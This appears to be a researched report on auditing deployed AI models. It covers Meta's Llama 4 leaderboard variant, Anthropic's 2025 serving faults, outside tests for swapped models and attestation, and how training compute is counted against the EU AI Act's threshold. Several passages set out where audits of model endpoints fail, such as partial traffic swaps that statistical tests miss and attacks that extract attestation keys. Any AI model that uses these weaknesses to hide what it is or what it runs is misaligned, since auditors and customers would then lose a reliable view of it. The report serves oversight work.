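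Testing for dangerous abilities without classifiers makes sense because classifiers can fail, and a thief who copied the weights would not have to run them. But 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the product customers use would do this, because AISI tested a different configuration. A test with every safeguard on would not show whether the model itself is dangerous, since a low score could come from a harmless model or from a good filter around a dangerous one. An auditor judging a deployment needs both results and needs to know which configuration produced each.

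The same document can report tests of different configurations. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, the company tested responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, but tested behaviour towards teenagers with its protections for under-18s in place. The card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so its score for GPT-5.6 Sol can differ from the one OpenAI gave at launch even if both are correct.

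OpenAI has also changed the card since publishing it on 3 September 2026. The change log has six entries for the first 26 days. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier test. The same day it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on "dots", a product that runs on Astra. Someone who saved the card on launch day has the wrong HealthBench scores but can find this out from the log. The Homeland Security inventory, by contrast, changed in July 2026 without explanation.

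Developers publish some model cards late and others not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, but didn't publish the model card until 16 April, so for three weeks people used the model without being able to read its safety test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the two share an underlying model. That is reasonable for the weights, but the o3 card doesn't describe any differences caused by the software around them.

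### Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena

LMArena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings and ranks the models. Developers care about the ranking because buyers and reporters read it.

Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and let anyone download the weights. In its announcement, it gave Maverick an LMArena rating of 1417, second on the site behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta disclosed there that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which a note on a chart described as optimised for conversation, but developers could not download that version.

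Within days, users noticed that the Maverick on LMArena wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the version they had downloaded did not. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers and votes. It said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected of developers, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that LMArena would change its rules. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by about 11 April, below models that were many months old.

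Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, attributed reports of uneven quality to cloud companies still adjusting their software, which he said would take several days. This may explain some complaints, since serving software does affect answers, but it can't explain the ranking, because Meta had submitted a different model.

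In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis but did not dispute that it offered private testing to developers. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best one's rating will tend to overstate how good that variant is, since some variants score well partly by luck.

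An auditor could have checked the rating in Meta's announcement against LMArena's own site, which Meta did not control, and the figures would have matched. The rating was accurate for the model LMArena tested, but the mistake was applying it to a different model with nearly the same name. Outsiders caught this quickly because Meta had released Maverick's weights, so they could run the model themselves and compare. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, users could have suspected a difference but would have found it much harder to show.

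### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

A developer can also lose track of its own deployed configuration. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the routing and serving software that made Claude's answers worse for some users.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix from 4 September |
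| Servers occasionally produced characters that made no sense in context | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug could discard the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 when it began. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and it accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. While the fault lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message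 go to the wrong kind of server.

The routing fault had gone unidentified for about three weeks when Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and it lasted 30 days before it was fixed. The other two faults lasted between three and eighteen days, depending on the model.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Claude computes a probability for each possible next token and picks at random among the likelier ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the software on Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and sometimes ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a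 shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. That shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model set-ups and batch sizes (how many requests a chip handles together). The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

Anthropic's own tests missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and says it will now run quality tests continuously on the live system.

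The company also published its account in stages. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, a post on his software blog, quotes an early notice that listed two faults. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025). The post-mortem of 17 September described three faults. Anthropic marked the incident resolved that evening, although the post-mortem gives 18 September as the completion date for the routing fix on Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. Each version was more accurate than the last, and a customer who read only the first would have missed the fault in Opus 4.1.

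An outside auditor who sent Sonnet 4 a thousand separate requests in mid-August would almost certainly have reported that the service was normal. About eight of the requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those eight would still have received good answers. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages in it usually went there too. An auditor who asked everything in one long conversation would therefore probably have seen either no faults or a great many.

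Misrouting also varied by sales channel, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud platform. The other two faults affected neither platform. So a test through Google's cloud in late August could have shown that Claude worked properly there, but that result would have been misleading about the service Anthropic sold directly.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which some users had suspected it of doing. The detail in the post-mortem, much of it embarrassing, makes the account more believable, but outsiders would need the routing logs and the dated history of the serving software to check it, and Anthropic holds both.

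### Measuring a change from outside

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early attempt to measure such changes from outside. They gave the same tasks to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved considerably. They concluded that the "same" service can change substantially within a few months and should be monitored continuously.

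Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On that evidence, neither version could test for primes, and only the usual answer had changed. In the programming test, the June version had added formatting marks around its code, so the study's script counted it as code that would not run.

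The figures of 84% and 51% come from the revised study, which tested both primes and composites. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June result still looks like the model was giving the same answer every time. The March result is harder to explain that way. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less willing to work step by step when asked. That is a change in behaviour rather than ability, so the objection still has force. But for an auditor of records, either kind of change makes an old test result out of date. A hospital that had tuned its prompts to the March version would have had to test them again in June, even if the model could still do the same tasks in principle.

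Two snapshots also can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) gave ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and a smaller set every day, which narrows down the date of a change. Benchmark scores are still a coarse measure, as Anthropic found in 2025.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a different question. Instead of checking whether answers are right, they check whether two sources produce the same mix of answers. One source is a reference, such as the weights that Meta published, which an auditor can run on rented chips. The other is an endpoint, the web address to which customers send requests. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

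MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

x and x′ are two answers from the first source, y and y′ are two from the second, E is the average over many such pairs, and the kernel k measures how similar two answers are. If the sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

In an invented example with one yes-or-no question, the first endpoint answers "yes" 70% of the time and the second 50%. Let k be 1 when two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

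- Two answers from the first endpoint match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Two answers from the second match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One answer from each match with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50.

MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

Because an auditor sees only a sample of answers, chance alone will make the estimate differ from zero. To check whether chance explains the difference, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups, and recompute the statistic each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. In the example, the auditor needs about 90 answers from each endpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% false alarm rate, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages.

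Real answers are often paragraphs long, and two paragraphs almost never match exactly, even from the same model. Gao and colleagues therefore use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations of known changes, with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantisation (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits) and watermarking (altering word choices so that software can later recognise the text). The test usually detected even light retraining, but it was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits per number to 16. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but detected swaps between closely related ones, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1,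 only about 75% of the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because 16-bit weights are commonly used, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven of the 31 failed. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. Every Perplexity endpoint failed every test. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that changes the model's answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a regulator or customer could repeat it.

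The distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and states that none of the companies saw the work before publication. The code and data are public, so anyone can rerun the test.

A failed test shows that an endpoint differs from the reference, but not why or whether its answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The test also needs a trustworthy reference. Outsiders can't run the weights of closed models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so an auditor can only compare the endpoint with its own past answers. That comparison reveals changes, but not whether the first sample came from the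 model the company had tested.

The test's main weakness is that it needs many more answers to detect a partial change. If the provider in the example sends only a tenth of requests to the second model, the mixture answers "yes" 68% of the time. MMD² depends on the square of the difference in "yes" rates, so it falls a hundredfold, from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the auditor needs about 8,400 answers from each source instead of 90. At the 0.8% share with which Anthropic's routing fault began, detecting even a fault that changed answers this much would take more than a million answers from each source. At the 16% peak, it would take about 3,300.

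*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested this weakness directly, with providers that swap models for a random part of their traffic. When a provider had replaced a smaller model with a compressed version, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a power of 0.05 means the test flags a dishonest provider no more often than an honest one. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, apparently because the serving software differed, and concludes that such tests can't be fully trusted. These results are considerably worse than those of Gao and colleagues, so an auditor should probably respond to a failed test by asking for the provider's logs, and should not take a pass as proof that the provider ran the model it claimed.

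### Checks that need the provider's help

Models choose words at random, so an auditor needs many answers to tell two models apart with a statistical test. *DiFR* (2025) compares several newer methods that reduce the randomness. In the rank-based uniformity test, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint for each prompt, generates about a hundred from a trusted copy of the model, and checks where the endpoint's answer ranks among them in probability. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. The auditor needs the trusted copy's probabilities, but only answers from the provider.

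A provider can greatly reduce the number of answers an auditor needs by sharing the seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. An auditor with the same weights and seed can work out which token the model should have picked at each step, so each token is a separate check. Small differences between chips will cause a few mismatches, and a different model or a faulty token selector will cause many more. But somebody has to hold a trusted copy of the weights. For a closed model, that means an auditor the developer trusts or a secure facility on the developer's premises.

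For a stricter check, a provider can attach to each output a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it, which anyone can verify without seeing the weights. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. A large language model makes a separate prediction for every token, or hundreds per page, so the method is far too slow for these models for now.

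Attested inference replaces the proof with a signature from the chip. The provider loads the model and its serving software into a protected area of the processor, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer installed. A customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with a published list. Apple does this for some AI features on its phones. It publishes the software its servers run, and a phone will not send a request to a server whose signed hash is missing from a public log. Others have proposed related chip-based methods for checking training runs.

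Attestation helps an auditor only if someone recorded the right hash. If AISI noted the hash of the checkpoint it tested and customers could see the hash of the one answering them, a mismatch like Mythos Preview's would be obvious on the first day. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt and the classifiers, or the provider could change them undetected. A valid signature proves only that the approved software is running. Anthropic's compiler bug was in software the company had deliberately deployed, so the signature would still have been valid.

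The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the secret keys behind such signatures. It requires physical access to the machine, which an outside criminal seldom has but a dishonest provider has routinely. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and reached a similar judgement about the field. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but they are ready for use only if the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari's list of threats from deployers includes subverting attestation and lying about which model is running.

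### What the European documentation form records

Developers mostly record model versions in their own ways, but the European Union has begun to standardise these records. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories agree to fill in for each model they place on the European market.

The form has fields for a unique model name, the publicly available versions it covers, the release date, and any earlier model that the developer modified to make this one. It also has a field for evidence of authenticity, where available, such as a hash if the company distributes the files or the service's web address if it doesn't. Signatories have to update the form when relevant information changes, including when they release an updated version of the same model, and have to keep old forms for ten years after the model first went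 on the market. An auditor could use the old forms to reconstruct what a company had declared on a given date.

However, the company decides what counts as a version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, changes a developer makes to a model after its main training run do not create a new model, so one form can cover many checkpoints. Companies send the form to the EU's AI Office when it asks and share part of the contents with businesses that build on the model, but the public doesn't see it.

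The authenticity field is useful for a model like Llama 4 Maverick, because anyone who held both files could have used a hash on the form to see that the LMArena entry and the download were different. For a closed model, the field may contain only a web address. Anthropic's service kept the same address before, during and after the faults of August 2025, while the software behind it changed several times. To know what was running at that address on a particular day, an auditor would need a dated log of every change to the deployed configuration, which the form doesn't require.

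## Training compute and the European Union's threshold

The European documentation form also has a field for training compute. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, the EU's AI Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the European market. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer estimates this compute figure itself, mostly from its own logs.

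### How 10^25 FLOP became the line

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's success and agreed on the threshold in December 2023. The Commission said then that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold.

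The United States already had a compute threshold for reporting by then. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters, with their locations, if a cluster's peak capacity in one data centre reached 10^20 FLOP/s. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster of that size would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

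The department began collecting reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on any such training run or cluster, and on their plans for the next six months. A 40-day run could start and finish between two quarterly reports, so officials would have depended on the companies' stated plans for advance warning. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

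The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

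The Commission favours training compute partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and the Act allows exceptions. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission will then consider, among other things, how far the total exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Although the total doesn't always decide how the law treats a model, it determines which developers must notify the Commission.

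### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of computation that counts and computation that doesn't.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, and later fine-tuning by the developer | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that the developer keeps private | Yes, including data it threw away |
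| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model when a smaller one learns to imitate it (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training | No |
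| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

An auditor needs different records for each row, and some of them are easy to lose. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. An auditor who looked only at the finished dataset would count only a tenth of that computation.

The rule on distillation leaves the largest gap between the legal total and the compute a model depends on. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, then 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model that learns from it. The small model is below the threshold unless the compute used to generate private data for it with the large model brings its total over.

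A company that modifies someone else's model also needs to know the original's total training compute. If the modification uses more than a third of that total, the Commission normally treats the company as the provider of a new model. A company that can't find out or estimate the total must instead compare its modification with a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

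So a missing record can change a company's legal position. Suppose the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the modification took 5 × 10^24. A modifier who knows the original total can show that the modification used 5% of it, far below a third, and has no new duties. If the modifier doesn't know the total, the substitute figure applies. The modification exceeds that figure, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

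### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware method starts from the machines. Multiply the number of chips N by the time they ran in seconds L, by the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s H, and by utilisation U, the share of that peak that the chips achieved on average:

C = N × L × H × U

Most of the difficulty in estimating training compute comes from utilisation, the share of their peak performance that chips actually achieve. Chips spend much of a large training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large runs. For an image model that used 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed 50% and estimated about 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which it normally regards a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. At 30%, which is also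 within the typical range, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold.

"Utilisation" also has two meanings. Monitoring software commonly reports it as the share of time in which a chip was doing anything, but the formula uses the share of peak arithmetic the chip achieved. A chip can be close to 100% on the first measure and at 35% on the second, and in that case putting the first figure into the formula would nearly triple the total.

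A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, since chips work faster on shorter numbers. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained on a single chip for a week, but its developers didn't report the format or how they used the chip, so Epoch AI estimates that its total training compute could vary fourfold. Some engineers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how manufacturers describe their chips. By that count, a log showing 6 × 10^24 "multiply-adds" represents 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

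The architecture method ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. For a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it processed in training. Most of the work is multiplying inputs by tables of weights, and for each token, every weight in a table costs about six operations:

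- To produce an answer (the forward pass), the software multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a sum. That is 2 FLOP.
- To learn from its error, the software first works backwards and calculates how the error depends on each input, so that it can correct the layers below. This uses the same table again, for another 2.
- It then calculates how the error depends on the weight itself and adds the result to a running total over all tokens, for a final 2.

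Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database.

The formula works for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, P should be the number used per token. D must count a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so an auditor who used the size of the dataset as D would get a total 164 times too small.

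The two methods can also differ for a legitimate reason. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 operations to the 6, so a count taken from the chips would be a third higher than the legal total, which excludes the repeated work. A developer using the hardware method has to know how much work its software repeated and subtract it.

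Epoch AI prefers the architecture method when it has the data, because the hardware method usually needs a guess about utilisation. Developers may use either, or any other method that meets the Commission's standard of accuracy.

### One run on both sides of the line

A hypothetical training run on 8,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, lasts 40 days, or 3,456,000 seconds. At full speed it would perform 2.76 × 10^25 operations, so it would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 at a utilisation of about 36%. At 35% utilisation the total is 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold, and at 40% it is 1.1 × 10^25, above it. Over the typical range of 30% to 50%, the total could be anywhere from 8.3 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25.

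| What happened | What the records show | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, one week of logs lost | 9.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 35% utilisation, plus a fine-tuning run on 2,000 chips for two weeks that nobody added | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

In both cases the model is above the threshold, but the records put it below. The auditor is more likely to detect the lost week. If the model has 150 billion parameters and processed 12 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP without any chip logs, and the gap between that and 9.1 × 10^24 gives the auditor a reason to look for missing time. Neither method finds the missing fine-tuning run, because its tokens are absent from the records too. That run was about 8% of the total, and an eleven-day run on 1,000 chips would have been enough to cross the threshold.

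The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 9.7 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. The margin rules out a total above the 10^25 threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and rules out a total below the threshold only if the figure is above about 1.43 × 10^25. Between those figures, an estimate can meet the Commission's standard and still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. If errors are equally likely in either direction, and 95% of such estimates are within the margin, a model reported at 9.7 × 10^24 has about a 41% chance of exceeding the threshold.

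The margin of error sets how accurate a developer's compute estimate has to be, and the developer itself judges whether the estimate is good enough. The threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers are supposed to document their assumptions, method and uncertainty, which would let an auditor see whether a figure such as 35% came from the logs or was chosen for convenience.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission wants them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, because they allocate chips in advance and can usually predict it. The notice describes the method and gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, despite a 30% margin of error.

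If the developer in the example had planned for 40% utilisation, the two weeks would have started when it made that plan, probably before training began. If it had planned for 35% but got 40%, the deadline would depend on when it compared its logs with the plan. A comparison on day 10 would show that the run was going to cross the threshold, and the developer would have to notify the Commission by day 24. If it never checked, the run would cross the threshold on day 36 and the notice would be due by day 50. The 26-day difference comes entirely from how often the developer adds up its own logs, which is why the Commission expects developers below the threshold to monitor their compute closely.

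To show that a notice was late, an auditor would need to prove when the developer knew its model would exceed the threshold. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, proposes a trigger that is easier to date. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that the duty to notify should arise when a developer commits the resources for the main training run. They also ask for clearer guidance on how certain the developer must be that the model will exceed the threshold. That guidance would matter a great deal to a developer with an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24, because the Commission asks for a notice once exceeding the threshold is "reasonably likely".

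Developers don't have to report estimates that fall below the threshold, so the Commission can't tell from the notices it receives whether any of those estimates are too low. It would have to ask developers for them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation that developers keep for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, covers the computational resources used for a model. But developers of open-source models don't have to keep that documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that wrongly estimates an open-source model's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, will therefore also conclude that it doesn't have to keep the record that could expose the mistake.

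### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI estimates training compute from papers, announcements and news reports. When a developer publishes neither the size of the model and its data nor the hardware used, Epoch AI often infers the compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across tests.

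Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known totals of some models and estimating them from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. For a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it gave 2.0 × 10^25. Five models in the test were below the European Union's threshold, and the method placed these two above it.

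Epoch AI grades its estimates by the width of the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. A confident estimate of 10^25 therefore has a range of 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which is far wider than the range the Commission allows developers. The difference is reasonable because developers have the logs and Epoch AI doesn't.

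Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. Epoch AI grades nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure, only an argument that the total must be above the threshold. For OpenAI's o3, the argument is that the company probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips to do so. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out. It looked only for publicly disclosed models, so a model that a company kept for internal use would not appear.

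Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so close to the threshold that even an estimate meeting the Commission's standard could not settle whether they crossed it. Inflection AI said that one of them, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, the total Inflection AI had announced for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model. The assumption that the better model used at least as much compute is sensible, but Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because of it.

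A 30% error makes no difference for a model far above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26, 46 times the threshold, and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Accurate measurement matters most for developers of smaller models, closer to the threshold. The Act allows the Commission to move the threshold, which would change which developers these are. Erben and colleagues propose that the Commission review it regularly.

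Even an accurate compute total can be a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the main run on a huge body of text, as for the later stages, called post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance by doing more post-training.

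That conclusion concerns only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. But the Commission doesn't count exploratory experiments, so GPT-5, the more capable model, probably has the lower legal total. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the data, if the data are private, but excludes the larger model's training when the small model learns by distillation.

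The shift to post-training also makes the records harder to keep. When post-training was 1% of the total, a developer could leave it out and stay well within the 30% margin. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training for reasoning can grow tenfold every four months, at least for a while. In much of this work, the model generates answers and software scores them. The Commission's general rule seems to cover this, but the generated tokens won't appear in the pre-training dataset that people usually put into the formula.

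Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Its list can't be used to check this, because on 24 November 2026 it contained no model released that year. It also still listed Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025, as in training. The most useful public list therefore has no figures to compare with what developers tell the Commission about the closed models of 2026.

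### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to send a notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer. The other duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even if the notice is late.

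Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include almost every released model on Epoch AI's list, so for now most outside estimates are for the models the Commission has the least power over.

In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the Act, while Meta had not. The duty to notify comes from the Act, so it applies to Meta too. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, who wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Those companies are the least likely to have training compute near the threshold.

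The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers, whom the Commission has not named publicly, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The article does not list training compute among the subjects. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. A developer that had wrongly judged its model to be below the compute threshold might not have received those questions, unless the AI Office had formed its own view of the model.

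The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the possible ways to find training runs that a developer never declared, along with monitoring large clusters and comparing the results of the two estimation methods. An employee who worked on the forgotten fine-tuning run in the example would know about it even if no log of it reached the person who added up the total.

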